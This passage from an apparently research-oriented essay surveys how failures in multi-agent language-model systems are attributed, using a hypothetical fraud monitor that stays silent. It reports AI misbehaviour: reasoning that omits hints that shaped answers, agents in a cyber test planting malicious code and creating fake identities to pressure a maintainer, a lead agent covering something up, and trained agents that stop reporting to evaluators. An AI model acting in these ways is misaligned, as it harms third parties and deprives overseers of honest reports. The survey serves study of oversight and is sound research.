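That method assumes a joint policy for the whole team. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) covers teams whose agents each have their own policy, see only their surroundings and share no clock, so it may be impossible to tell which of two tasks came first. Its method builds a diagram containing only the orderings that the agents' histories establish, and its explanations use "may" for any others. For example, if agents 2 and 4 don't do task C when only task A is complete, the explanation might be that task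 B *may* need to be completed first.

In one study, 21 participants answered significantly more why-not questions correctly with these explanations than with a baseline that merged each agent's separate account. But the uncertainty can become overwhelming. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, an explanation of when they would do a task contained 153 conditions, all uncertain.

One could make the same comparison between case 17 and the cases in which monitor 4 did object. It might show that every objection followed a score of at least 0.8. That would be a useful clue, but the high scores might only have coincided with whatever prompted the objections. Somebody also has to choose which features to compare, and an explanation could not mention mismatched fonts on a receipt if nobody had listed them. If monitor 4 had never objected, there would be no cases to compare with case 17.

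### Reasons in a language model's own words

A language model can write out its reasoning before it acts and answer questions afterwards. Research from 2025 gives reason to be cautious about both kinds of explanation.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

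*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, and compares it with the explanation the model gave afterwards. One part of the computation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

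Newer models may behave differently, and neither experiment involved an agent that failed to raise an alarm. But the hint experiment shows why an investigator can't make the closed-world assumption about written reasoning. The customer's long history with the company may have influenced monitor 4's decision even if monitor 4's reasoning never mentions it.

Reasoning saved at the time is better evidence than a later answer, because the model wrote it before anyone knew that the payment was fraudulent. A question such as "why didn't you object to the forged receipt?" reveals that the receipt was forged. Even if the receipt had never appeared in its prompt, the model could respond that the signature had looked convincing.

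The investigator can check some of these reasons against the saved prompt and permissions, but would need new runs to find out whether the signature made any difference. If monitor 4 never ran on case 17, it produced no reasoning at the time, but a model asked about it later may still give a reason.

### The earliest step that would have changed the outcome

Researchers who study failures in multi-agent systems usually work from the transcript instead of questioning the agents. In failure attribution, a person or program reads the transcript of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined this problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and published a benchmark for it, Who&When.

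Their definition assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. Take a failed run, replace the action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged and let the later steps adjust. Then:

```
Δ(i, t) = 1 if the changed run succeeds, and 0 otherwise
decisive error = the pair (i, t) with Δ(i, t) = 1 and the smallest t
```

If correcting any of several mistakes would have rescued the run, the definition selects the earliest.

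The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems that were trying to answer research questions, mostly using the web. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, whose logs have at most ten steps. The other, Magentic-One, was built by hand and has logs of up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They judged the effect of a correction by reading the log, so the benchmark's answers depend on their opinions about what would have happened.

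Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model as the judge. Giving it the whole log at once was the most accurate way to identify the agent, at 53.5%. Going through the log one step at a time was the most accurate way to identify the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, the whole-log method identified the right step less often than random guessing would have.

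### Better results from dependency graphs

Several methods from 2026 first turn the log into a graph that shows which steps used information from earlier ones. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, present one called EMFA, which works as follows:

1. It finds the step at which the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
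2. It builds the graph and traces the relevant information backwards from that step.
3. It goes through the traced steps in order, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected.
4. It looks separately for loops in which agents kept working on the same problem without progress.
5. It selects up to four candidate errors and asks a language model which correction would have saved the run.

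This resembles tracing provenance, but a language model infers most of the links from text, whereas in Y! and PUG each link comes from a rule and a recorded fact. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents the CHIEF system, acknowledges that an invented link could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which forms a first guess from the graph, then estimates how much the outcome would improve if neighbouring steps were corrected. The table gives each system's accuracy on Who&When. Some methods receive the correct answer to the research question, which makes mistakes easier to spot but may not be available in practice.

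| Method | Given the correct answer? | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMFA | no | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| CHIEF | no | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| CHIEF | yes | 77.6% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| DCFA, best model for each set | yes | not reported | 24.1% | not reported | 53.2% |

These are large improvements on the 2025 results. For long logs, the highest step accuracy reported in these papers is 41.4%, from FAMAS, a 2025 method that had the correct answer and repeated the failed task many times. Without the answer, the best method identifies the wrong step in half of the short logs and two thirds of the long ones. This accuracy may be enough to help a developer decide where to look first, but it is a weak basis for holding one agent responsible.

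The results also come from only 184 failures. A successor, Who&When Pro, has about 12,000 failed runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that several methods for tracing failures often wrongly blamed agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run, an error that matters particularly for monitors. These agents were also frequent sources of real failures, but earlier mistakes tend to become visible when they act. The paper presents AgentLocate, in which several evaluators review a judge's first guess and their comments become training data for the judge. Without the correct answer, AgentLocate named the right agent in 69.0% of the short test logs and the right step in 38.1%.

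### An agent with no step to correct

Suppose the transcript for case 17 has three steps. An intake agent forwards the request and receipt, a refund agent approves the payment, and the payment server pays. Monitor 4 also received the receipt and should have objected, but wrote nothing.

The definition can't select monitor 4 because it covers only pairs of an agent and a step at which that agent acted, and monitor 4 never acted. If refusing the refund counts as the correct action at step 2, the refund agent made the decisive error. If the refund agent couldn't detect forgery and approved the request as instructed, the blame might move to the payment server, which also followed its instructions, or the method might find no decisive error.

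If the monitor records a verdict for every case, as the previous section suggested, it has a step in the transcript. Monitor 4's "no objection" appears between the approval and the payment, and replacing it with an objection would have stopped the payment. But if refusing the refund at step 2 would also have prevented the loss, the definition still selects the refund agent, because step 2 came first. Because a check comes after the thing it is meant to check, the earliest-step rule selects the original mistake over the failure to catch it whenever correcting either would have prevented the loss.

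This rule is reasonable for a developer who wants to repair the first thing that went wrong, but it is wrong for someone asking why nobody caught the mistake, since the answer it gives will often be the agent that made the mistake.

Silence also has no single moment at which to make the correction. If monitor 4 had ten minutes to object, an objection at any time in that period would have worked. The earliest time is when the receipt arrived, but nobody could reasonably call the monitor's silence an omission yet.

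When several agents have to act together, correcting one of them may change nothing. In the earlier example, only three votes can stop the payment, so no single correction prevents the failure and there is no decisive error. *DCFA* extends the definition of a decisive error to failures with several causes by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most, but here one vote doesn't reduce it at all. The responsibility score handles this case better because it counts each missing vote as a cause.

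A possible remedy is to add a missed turn to the transcript wherever the records establish an omission. Under the earlier omission rule, the program would insert an entry for monitor 4 at its deadline, and an analyst could then test what an objection would have changed. The program would also have to report missed turns separately from the earliest error, or that error would hide them again.

### How benchmarks label inaction

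The multi-agent benchmarks attach such failures to something an agent did. Like Who&When, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) scores the responsible agent and the decisive step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), annotators mark each recorded action as correct or incorrect and say what the agent should have done instead. In one sample, the label is on a browsing agent's visit to other pages, and the note explains that the agent should have scrolled down the page instead.

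*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) has similar rules. If an agent mishandles an error message from a tool, annotators can mark that step as contributing to the failure. If it repeats a failed query, they mark every repetition after the first. The benchmark excludes runs that failed purely because of infrastructure errors. That makes sense for a test of agents' behaviour, but it could exclude a run that failed because an objection was lost between two machines.

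Even when an omission can be tied to a step, it may be unclear which agent was responsible. In the example Wang and colleagues use to introduce CHIEF, a system fails because it ignores a requirement that a place be within a five-minute walk. The error could be the coordinating agent's omission at step 14 or the browsing agent's negligence at step 16. EMFA explicitly checks for omitted actions, but it too must name an agent and a step at which that agent acted.

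A case from *DCFA* shows how a method for explaining failures can pass over a missing check. A system had to find the character missing from a short program. At step 8 a browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, and at step 9 the coordinator passed them on without checking them. At step 12 another agent made up a solution. The method selected step 12, because correcting it would have reduced the failure most, and listed the coordinator's failure to check only as a contributing error.

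Aegis-Bench, one of the test sets used for AgentLocate, comes closer to covering agents that fail to act. It has no step labels and scores methods on whether they identify the faulty agent and its type of error. A benchmark in this format could include an agent that did nothing if one of the error types were a failure to act.

### A benchmark that separates omissions

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, do label omissions separately, though for single agents. Their benchmark, SILENT-Bench, contains failures in which an agent serving a simulated airline or retail customer leaves the task undone without any error message. They divide these failures into two kinds:

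- In a harmful action, some step makes the goal impossible to reach, such as a wrong change to the database.
- In an omission, the agent stops while the goal is still within reach.

For a harmful action, the decisive step is the one that put the goal out of reach. It is found by checking, after each change to the database, whether the correct actions could still lead to the right result. An omission has no such step, so the decisive step is set by convention at the point where the agent gave up, either by handing the task to a person or by using a tool for the last time.

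When they checked 596 failures by one model, only 66, or 11%, had a decisive step that this method could verify. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail. The rest had only the conventional label, which inflated the apparent accuracy of always naming the last step without reading anything. That rule was right 67% to 96% of the time on the sets dominated by omissions, but did little better than chance on failures with a verified step.

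The convention also affected the scores of the language models used as judges. One judge identified the labelled step in 41% of airline failures by a small agent. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to use the give-up point for omissions, its accuracy rose to 85%. For a larger agent, the judge's accuracy rose from 5% to 31%. Much of its apparent error therefore came from applying a different convention from the one used for the labels, and its higher score doesn't show that it identified why the agent gave up.

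It can be hard even to tell from a transcript that an agent failed to act, because a successful run may end with the same polite handover to a person. Naagarajan and Streif measured how often each detector gave a failed run a higher suspicion score than a successful one, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model reading the transcripts scored 0.43. Comparing each transcript's text with those of successful runs scored 0.55, though this method reached 0.81 on a smaller set of runs where a different model played the customer. Comparing the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs, scored 0.79.

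That signal can't yet replace human review. If the detector is set to flag 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of its alerts would be real failures when 5% of runs fail, and only 6% when 1% fail. The signal also doesn't show why the agent did not act.

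## Does rerunning a language-model agent show why it did not speak up?

Rerunning an agent can show what it would have done with different information, which a transcript can't. In an executed counterfactual, an investigator restores the system to a point before the agent failed to speak up, changes one thing, continues the run and compares the outcome with unchanged reruns. For case 17, the investigator might restore monitor 4 to the moment before it read the receipt and add a note that the customer had previously sent a forged receipt. If monitor 4 objects more often with the note than without it, the missing note helps to explain its silence.

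After part of a run is changed, the agent has to continue from that point, because editing a finished log would not show whether the agent would have repeated a mistake or recovered from it. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) studies agents that search for information in several rounds. It replaces the evidence from one round and resumes the agent at the next.

### The case for running the test

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim attributing an agent's behaviour to something in its history should be supported by an executed counterfactual test, or by an estimation method that such tests have validated. Someone reading a finished transcript can't tell what caused the failure from what merely happened in the same run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite MAST, a list of 14 types of failure based on 150 transcripts,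 whose creators reported that failures to verify were also frequent in successful runs. Finding a missing check in a failed run is therefore not enough to show that it contributed to the failure.

They divide what an investigator has to restore into three parts. The environment includes the files and databases that the agent can change. The process state includes the random numbers that the running programs use. The history is what the agent can see of the run so far. The test restores all three but changes only the history, in one of four ways:

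- repair the errors in it
- attribute the same text to a different source
- replace it with neutral text of the same length, to check whether length alone matters
- insert an error, an outdated value or a summary

One possible repair is to add a warning that nobody sent. But if the warning had arrived at 9:00, another agent might have frozen the customer's account by 9:05. A rerun that starts at 9:05 with the warning in the history and the account still open would then test a situation that might never have occurred. To measure the warning's full effect, the investigator has to start the rerun before 9:00 or change the account's status too.

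Such tests seem to be uncommon. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify notes on 41 papers about why agents fail. One model found one paper in which researchers restored a working state in the middle of a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. The papers came from Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own reading list, so these numbers don't show how common the practice is in the field overall.

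### Copies that match each other but not the original

A rerun is useful only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for agents, with tool calls that failed at random. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from how they restored the system. For each of 24 states, they compared restored copies with one another and with the original run, which had continued without being restored.

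| Comparison | States that differed, 5% of calls failing | States that differed, 20% of calls failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| A restored copy with the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, with the position in the random stream also restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved files were identical in every case. The difference came from the random numbers, which a computer takes from a fixed sequence set by a starting number, or seed. The original run had already used part of its sequence when the researchers saved a state. The saved files didn't record how much, so every copy started the sequence from the beginning. As a result, the copies all had the same tool failures, but these differed from the original run's.

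An investigator who compared only the copies would have concluded that the restoration worked. Comparing final results would also have missed the problem, because the script retried each failed call until it succeeded and always reached the same result. A language model might not keep retrying. If monitor 4 failed to look up the customer's past refunds, it might just return "no objection". Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a model does.

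They had a different problem in AppWorld, another simulated environment. When they copied saved database files back into place, the program kept using the version in its memory and gave no error message. They noticed only because they checked the restored state.

Hosted models are even harder to replay. When the researchers sent identical requests with the same seed to a model run by another company, none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four comparisons is a very small sample, but the mismatches are another reason to compare rates over many reruns instead of single runs.

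### Four methods that rerun agents

Several recent methods already rerun agents from the middle of a run. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) try to repair failed runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures how much each step affected the outcome. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) makes successful runs fail to build a benchmark.

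| Method | What it changes | How it restores the state | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoVer | The coordinating agent's plan or its messages to other agents | Loads a checkpoint saved at that step | 18–28% of edited runs succeeded in one agent system and 49% in another |
| REFLECT | Adds a message that repairs a suspected error | Resumes from a recorded conversation, but does not state how it restores the rest | Located errors more accurately than other methods with the same auditing model, on four benchmarks |
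| Causal Agent Replay | Repeats a decision, or changes an action, tool result, history or model | Keeps the recorded actions before that step | Found the planted causes in two artificial models |
| Who&When Pro | Adds an instruction that introduces an error | Re-executes the recorded steps | Produced 12,326 failed runs with a known error |

According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the four reports how often its restored runs matched the originals.

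DoVer starts with a guess, based on the transcript, about which step went wrong. It turns the guess into an edit and runs the edited version three times. The guess counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit but make little or no progress. On the two harder sets of tasks, 58% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edit.

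In one inconclusive case, the coordinating agent kept planning and never called the web-browsing agent. DoVer told the browsing agent to go straight to the end of an article, but that agent had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved this case and two others. An agent that still does nothing after an edit may therefore lack the means to act.

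A rerun that succeeds after an edit is weaker evidence about the cause of the failure than it seems. Ma and colleagues compare the edited runs with the original failure, so if an unchanged rerun would succeed half the time, an edit with no effect would also be validated half the time. An edit can also supply the solution without correcting that cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe two controls in REFLECT that address part of this problem, a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step.

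Causal Agent Replay directly estimates the role of chance by having the same model repeat a decision many times with nothing changed. Repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to affect the outcome. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference.

This rule suits questions about monitors better than the earliest-step rule does. If monitor 4 sometimes objects when it judges case 17 again, Shah's rule can select its verdict. But if monitor 4 stays silent in every rerun, repeating its decision changes nothing, so the rule cannot select its verdict and the search moves to an earlier step.

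Shah also divides the effect among steps that cause a failure only in combination. Suppose either of two monitors could have stopped the payment, so it went through only because both were silent. In a test with this structure, the method gave the two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step about 0. Unlike responsibility scores, these shares add up to the total effect, but they also don't reflect which monitor was assigned the case. Artificial models are also easier to test on than a real network, and Shah leaves out real tools with side effects, such as one that pays refunds.

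The Who&When Pro benchmark is built by re-executing successful runs up to a certain step and instructing the agent to make an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the errors that turned success into failure. Its labels are therefore better supported than an expert's opinion about what a correction would have done. The errors include inadequate verification, communication failure and over-reliance on other agents, all of which could lead an agent to stay silent. But an agent that omits a warning because it was told to may not resemble one that overlooked the danger.

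Inserting an error can also leave clues to its location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of the benchmark's systems the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning correctly located the error in 99.7% of 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

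### Writing in what an agent left out

An agent may stay silent because another agent did not pass something on. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, describe a procedure that could test this. They developed it to find out whether one type of error makes another more likely later in the run:

1. A language model rewrites the input or output of the step that contains the first error.
2. The agents continue from there, with all tool outputs kept as they were.
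3. A second model checks that the first error is gone. If it isn't, the run doesn't count.
4. A third check determines whether the later error still occurs.

The average reduction in the later error is the estimated effect.

Suppose the intake agent had information that the customer had sent a forged receipt before, but left it out of its message to monitor 4. The investigator could rewrite the message to include this information and treat monitor 4's silence as the later error. Without the check in step 3, the investigator might use a rewritten message that still lacked the information and wrongly conclude that including it made no difference.

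Keeping the tool outputs fixed excludes unrelated changes, but it can also prevent a warning from working. If the new message led monitor 4 to search for the customer's past refunds, the log would contain no result, because the original run never made that search.

The outcome also depends on the details of the warning, which the investigator should settle before running the test:

- Time: If the company confirmed the earlier fraud at 9:15, a note at 9:00 tests a warning that nobody could have sent. A note at 9:29 may leave too little time to stop a payment at 9:30.
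- Wording: "This customer sent a forged receipt in March" gives monitor 4 a fact to consider. "Object to this refund" would probably produce an objection whatever had caused the silence.
- Recipient: A note to monitor 4 tests monitor 4. With a note to all ten monitors, another one might stop the payment while monitor 4 remained silent.

### The same mistake from a different source

A statement's apparent source can matter too. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models problems in which their own earlier reasoning contained a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96. In some versions, they repeated the statement word for word as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory. They used the same wording in every version to ask the model to check for errors. A correction counted only if the model explicitly identified the false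 statement and rejected it.

| Model and task | Corrections, own reasoning only | Corrections, most effective outside source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 87% (memory) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% (user) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 70% (memory) |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% (user or memory) |

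The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. The increase was statistically significant in ten of them, where it ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the models already corrected at least two thirds of the errors in their own reasoning.

Models that didn't mention the false statement often worked out the right answer anyway, so a model's silence is poor evidence that it couldn't find the error. The silence matters in a network because another agent may later rely on the uncorrected statement.

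Repeating a statement changes more than its source, because it also sets the statement apart from the surrounding text. In a further test on one model, setting the repeated statement apart without naming a source produced part of the increase, and naming the source added more. The tasks were short and the models are no longer the newest, so the effect could be smaller on a current model that checks receipts.

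An investigator could use the same method on monitor 4. Suppose it wrote "the receipt looks genuine" early in its reasoning and later overlooked the mismatched fonts. The investigator could attribute that sentence to the intake agent and rerun the case. If monitor 4 then objected more often, its tendency not to question its own judgment would be part of the explanation for its silence. The result also means that an inserted warning should have the same source in every run, unless the investigator wants to test the effect of the source.

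### When the missing fact makes no difference

Giving a model a fact that seems obviously relevant may not change what it does. In July 2026, agents in a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such instances across 122 attempts (incident report, quoted in Willison, 2026). Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*).

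One possible explanation was that the model thought the target was part of the exercise. AISI tested this by replaying the scenario with Claude Mythos 5, and reported the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When AISI asked it about such an attack separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

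These replays concern a failure to hold back from an action, so they are only indirect evidence about a failure to speak up. Still, they give an investigator reason not to assume that monitor 4 would have objected if it had known about the earlier fraud. Asking monitor 4 whether it would object to a forged receipt cannot replace a rerun. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less and remarked more often that they were being tested. If a monitor recognises a rerun as a test, it may be more careful than it was in ordinary work.

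### Fifty reruns with and without a fraud note

A hypothetical test of case 17 shows what reruns can establish. A language model decides whether to flag the case. This time a supervisor is on duty, so a flag is enough for escalation. The investigator restores the state from just before the model reads the case, then runs the model 50 times with nothing changed and 50 times with an added note that the customer sent a forged receipt in March.

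| Version | Escalated | Not escalated | Escalation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 4 | 46 | 8% |
| With the fraud note | 31 | 19 | 62% |

The usual approximation for the difference between two proportions gives:

```
difference     = 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54
standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 50) ≈ 0.0786
95% interval   = 0.54 ± 1.96 × 0.0786, or about 0.39 to 0.69
```

The note raised the escalation rate by 54 percentage points (95% interval about 39 to 69), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If the restored network behaves like the original, the investigator can conclude that such a note would have made escalation much more likely.

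That is a claim about probability. It doesn't meet Y!'s standard of completeness as an explanation of why the agent stayed silent that day, because the agent escalated in four of the reruns with the same inputs.

The note might also have failed in the original run, as it did in 19 of the 50 reruns. The two escalation rates put bounds on the probability that it would have worked. At those rates, 8 of 100 unchanged runs would escalate and 92 would stay silent. If the same runs had the note and the same random draws, 62 would escalate. If those 62 include all 8 that escalated without the note, the note changed the outcome in 54 of the 92 silent runs. If they include none of the 8, it did so in 62. The probability that the note would have made a silent run escalate is therefore between 54/92 and 62/92, or 59% to 67%. Uncertainty in the two measured rates makes the true range wider.

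Using the same random numbers in both versions might narrow the range, but Shah notes that this is hard once the model receives different text in each.

Other changes besides adding the note might also have helped. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each make the same failed task succeed. If asking the model to examine the receipt's fonts would also have raised the escalation rate to 62%, the investigator would have two good explanations. Another useful test would be to run 50 more cases with a harmless note, such as "This customer opened an account in March". If the escalation rate rose just as much, the mention of fraud would not explain the increase.

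### When the original can't run again

These tests require the original model. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the company can run case 17 on a newer model, but that only shows whether the newer model would have spoken up. This substitution could mislead the company, since AISI found that newer Claude models behaved differently in the same scenario. A company that uses a hosted model should therefore run its tests soon after an incident. One that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep a copy.

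The environment may also have changed by the time anyone investigates. For example, the company may have closed the customer's account or updated its fraud database. Ma and colleagues had to collect new logs because the published logs of earlier failures contained only messages, which are not enough to restore a run. The investigator also needs a simulated payment server, or each rerun could pay the refund again. If the simulation accepts every objection but the real server sometimes ignored them, the reruns will make an objection look more effective than it would have been.

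Rerunning monitor 4 alone can show whether it would have objected, but not whether the payment would have stopped, because other agents may respond in ways that affect the outcome. The refund agent might reply that it has already verified the customer, and monitor 4 might then withdraw the objection. Another monitor might stay silent because monitor 4 is dealing with the case. *Introspecter*, a system for studying debates between language models, changes one agent's state mid-debate and simulates the later exchanges again, so the other agents can react.

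Doing the same for the refund network would mean restoring every agent to a compatible point. That is difficult if the agents run asynchronously, and Ma and colleagues left out logs from such agents. Nobody can restore the people in the network to an earlier state. Ana now knows the refund was fraudulent, so her response to the same alert today would be weak evidence of what she would have done that night.

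## What have studies and investigations found when nobody raised the alarm?

Rerunning monitor 4 could explain one missed alarm. To find out how common such failures are, researchers have sorted large collections of failed runs by what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early scheme called MAST, which groups types of failure under system design, misalignment between agents and weak verification. Several of these types are omissions, such as withholding information, failing to ask for clarification and skipping a check. A MAST label describes what a reader of the run sees going wrong, so it doesn't show where the mistake began or who had a chance to catch it.

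### Silence in failed debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in which teams of language models, typically three, five or seven, discussed a question or wrote code together. They studied the 3,211 runs that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Language models assigned the labels, and a run could have several:

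| Label | Runs | Share of 3,211 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor information sharing | 29 | 0.9% |
| Evidence or reasoning ignored or weakly challenged | 156 | 4.9% |
| An agent contributed little or nothing | 186 | 5.8% |
| A useful correction or warning ignored | 494 | 15.4% |
| Agreement reached too early | 1,913 | 59.6% |

Three people annotated each of 200 randomly chosen runs to check the automatic labels. For specific failure types, the automatic labels scored 0.84 against the agreed human labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

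By this count, agents ignored a warning more than twice as often as they failed to contribute. But "contributed little or nothing" includes agents that repeated others as well as those that returned a blank. Elsewhere in the same study, 46.3% of debates contained at least one blank or undecided answer, so the number of silences depends heavily on how silence is defined.

The counts also can't show that silence caused the failures. When Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates, they found communication errors in 34.6% of them, compared with 18.4% of failed ones. They attribute the difference mainly to the labelling prompt for successful debates, which caught minor problems that the one for failed debates missed.

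### Evidence that nobody acted on

In a second study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced each mistake in 95 failed runs from its origin to the point where it became visible. Of these runs, 88 came from the Who&When benchmark. In the median run, the agents reused the mistaken belief or plan in five recorded hops. Commonly, one agent formed a belief and passed it to another in a message, and an agent then acted on it.

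In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the transcript contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

A problem was flagged in 29 runs. The flag came from the agent that made the mistake or the agent coordinating it in 17 runs, from a tool or verifier in nine, and from another agent in three.

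None of the responses fully removed the mistake, partly because the sample was a collection of failed runs. If a warning had led to a full correction, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The study therefore doesn't show how often warnings fail.

The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and people have not yet checked its labels. In the Who&When runs, it placed the start of the mistake within one step of the human-labelled decisive step 59% of the time. The two steps can differ because a mistake can enter before the step that decides the outcome.

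Wang and colleagues applied MAST's labels to the same runs. The label "incorrect verification" fitted 44 of them, but the mistakes the verifiers missed had five different kinds of origin. Some verifiers approved an invented fact, while others checked a solution to the wrong task because the question had changed before it reached them. A better fact-checker would help with invented facts but not with changed questions.

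They also found that in 26 of the benchmark's 58 runs of Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. An investigator who read only the labels would look for that agent's mistake instead of the crash.

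### Colleagues that nobody asked

In the refund network, all the agents work for one company. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different people or organisations and can't see each other's files. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios and identified 20 types of failure. Software tagged the runs, and people checked the tags that mattered most. The study shows which failures occur but not how often.

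Several of the 20 are omissions. A lead agent may never contact a colleague that holds a document it needs, even though the colleague is in its directory. Whether it made contact depended mostly on whether the task named the colleague's documents. In one legal case, the lead's memo listed an expert report as "not provided", although another agent had the report and the lead had never asked for it. The lead had in effect made a closed-world assumption about its own folder, and a reader of the memo would probably conclude that nobody had the report.

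Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. In other runs, an agent had all the facts it needed to recognize a problem but did not recognize it.

Even a clear objection could go undetected. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent worked out that the compromised machine was vpn-gw-2 and told the lead agent, which had isolated vpn-gw-1 and was covering something up. The lead refused to change the target. The analyst described the conflict in its written account but entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the isolated machine, so a program that read only that field would show the two agents as agreeing.

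### Noticing a problem and reporting it

An agent that stays silent may have missed the problem or noticed it and said nothing. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models on 240 teamwork tasks, some of which included something that needed doing but was nobody's job. In one task, a supplier announces that prices will rise on Monday, the day a colleague on leave has planned an £18,640 order. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same notice four times but protected only its own orders.

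In a closer study of six models, the model never noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of the models took the initiative less often on a busy day (72% of runs) than on a quiet one (92%).

This suggests looking for overload or a missed clue before assuming that a silent agent was reluctant to speak. But it is hard to tell from an agent's messages which of these explains its silence. In the main test of all 18 models, Wu and colleagues counted a problem as noticed only if the model's messages showed it. They acknowledge that a model may recognise a problem without saying so, in which case it would look the same as one that noticed nothing.

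The five leading models scored 100% for reporting misconduct when a teammate openly falsified a result and asked them to go along with it. That is encouraging, but such open misconduct is easier to spot than a forged receipt among 200 ordinary ones.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) shows that agents can recognise a problem, refuse to take part and still not report it. The agents were trained with rewards for the group's results, then tested in 300 runs with eight agents each. They kept refusing to join a simulated cyberattack, even when their peers pressured them. But the share of runs in which agents reported to the evaluations team fell from 77% at training step 50 to 20% at step 100, and was zero from step 186 onward. One possible reason is that training never rewarded reports to people outside the group, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

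### Do agents speak up less when others are present?

People are less likely to help when they think others are present, a pattern psychologists call the bystander effect. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), participants heard what seemed to be somebody having a seizure over an intercom. Before it ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

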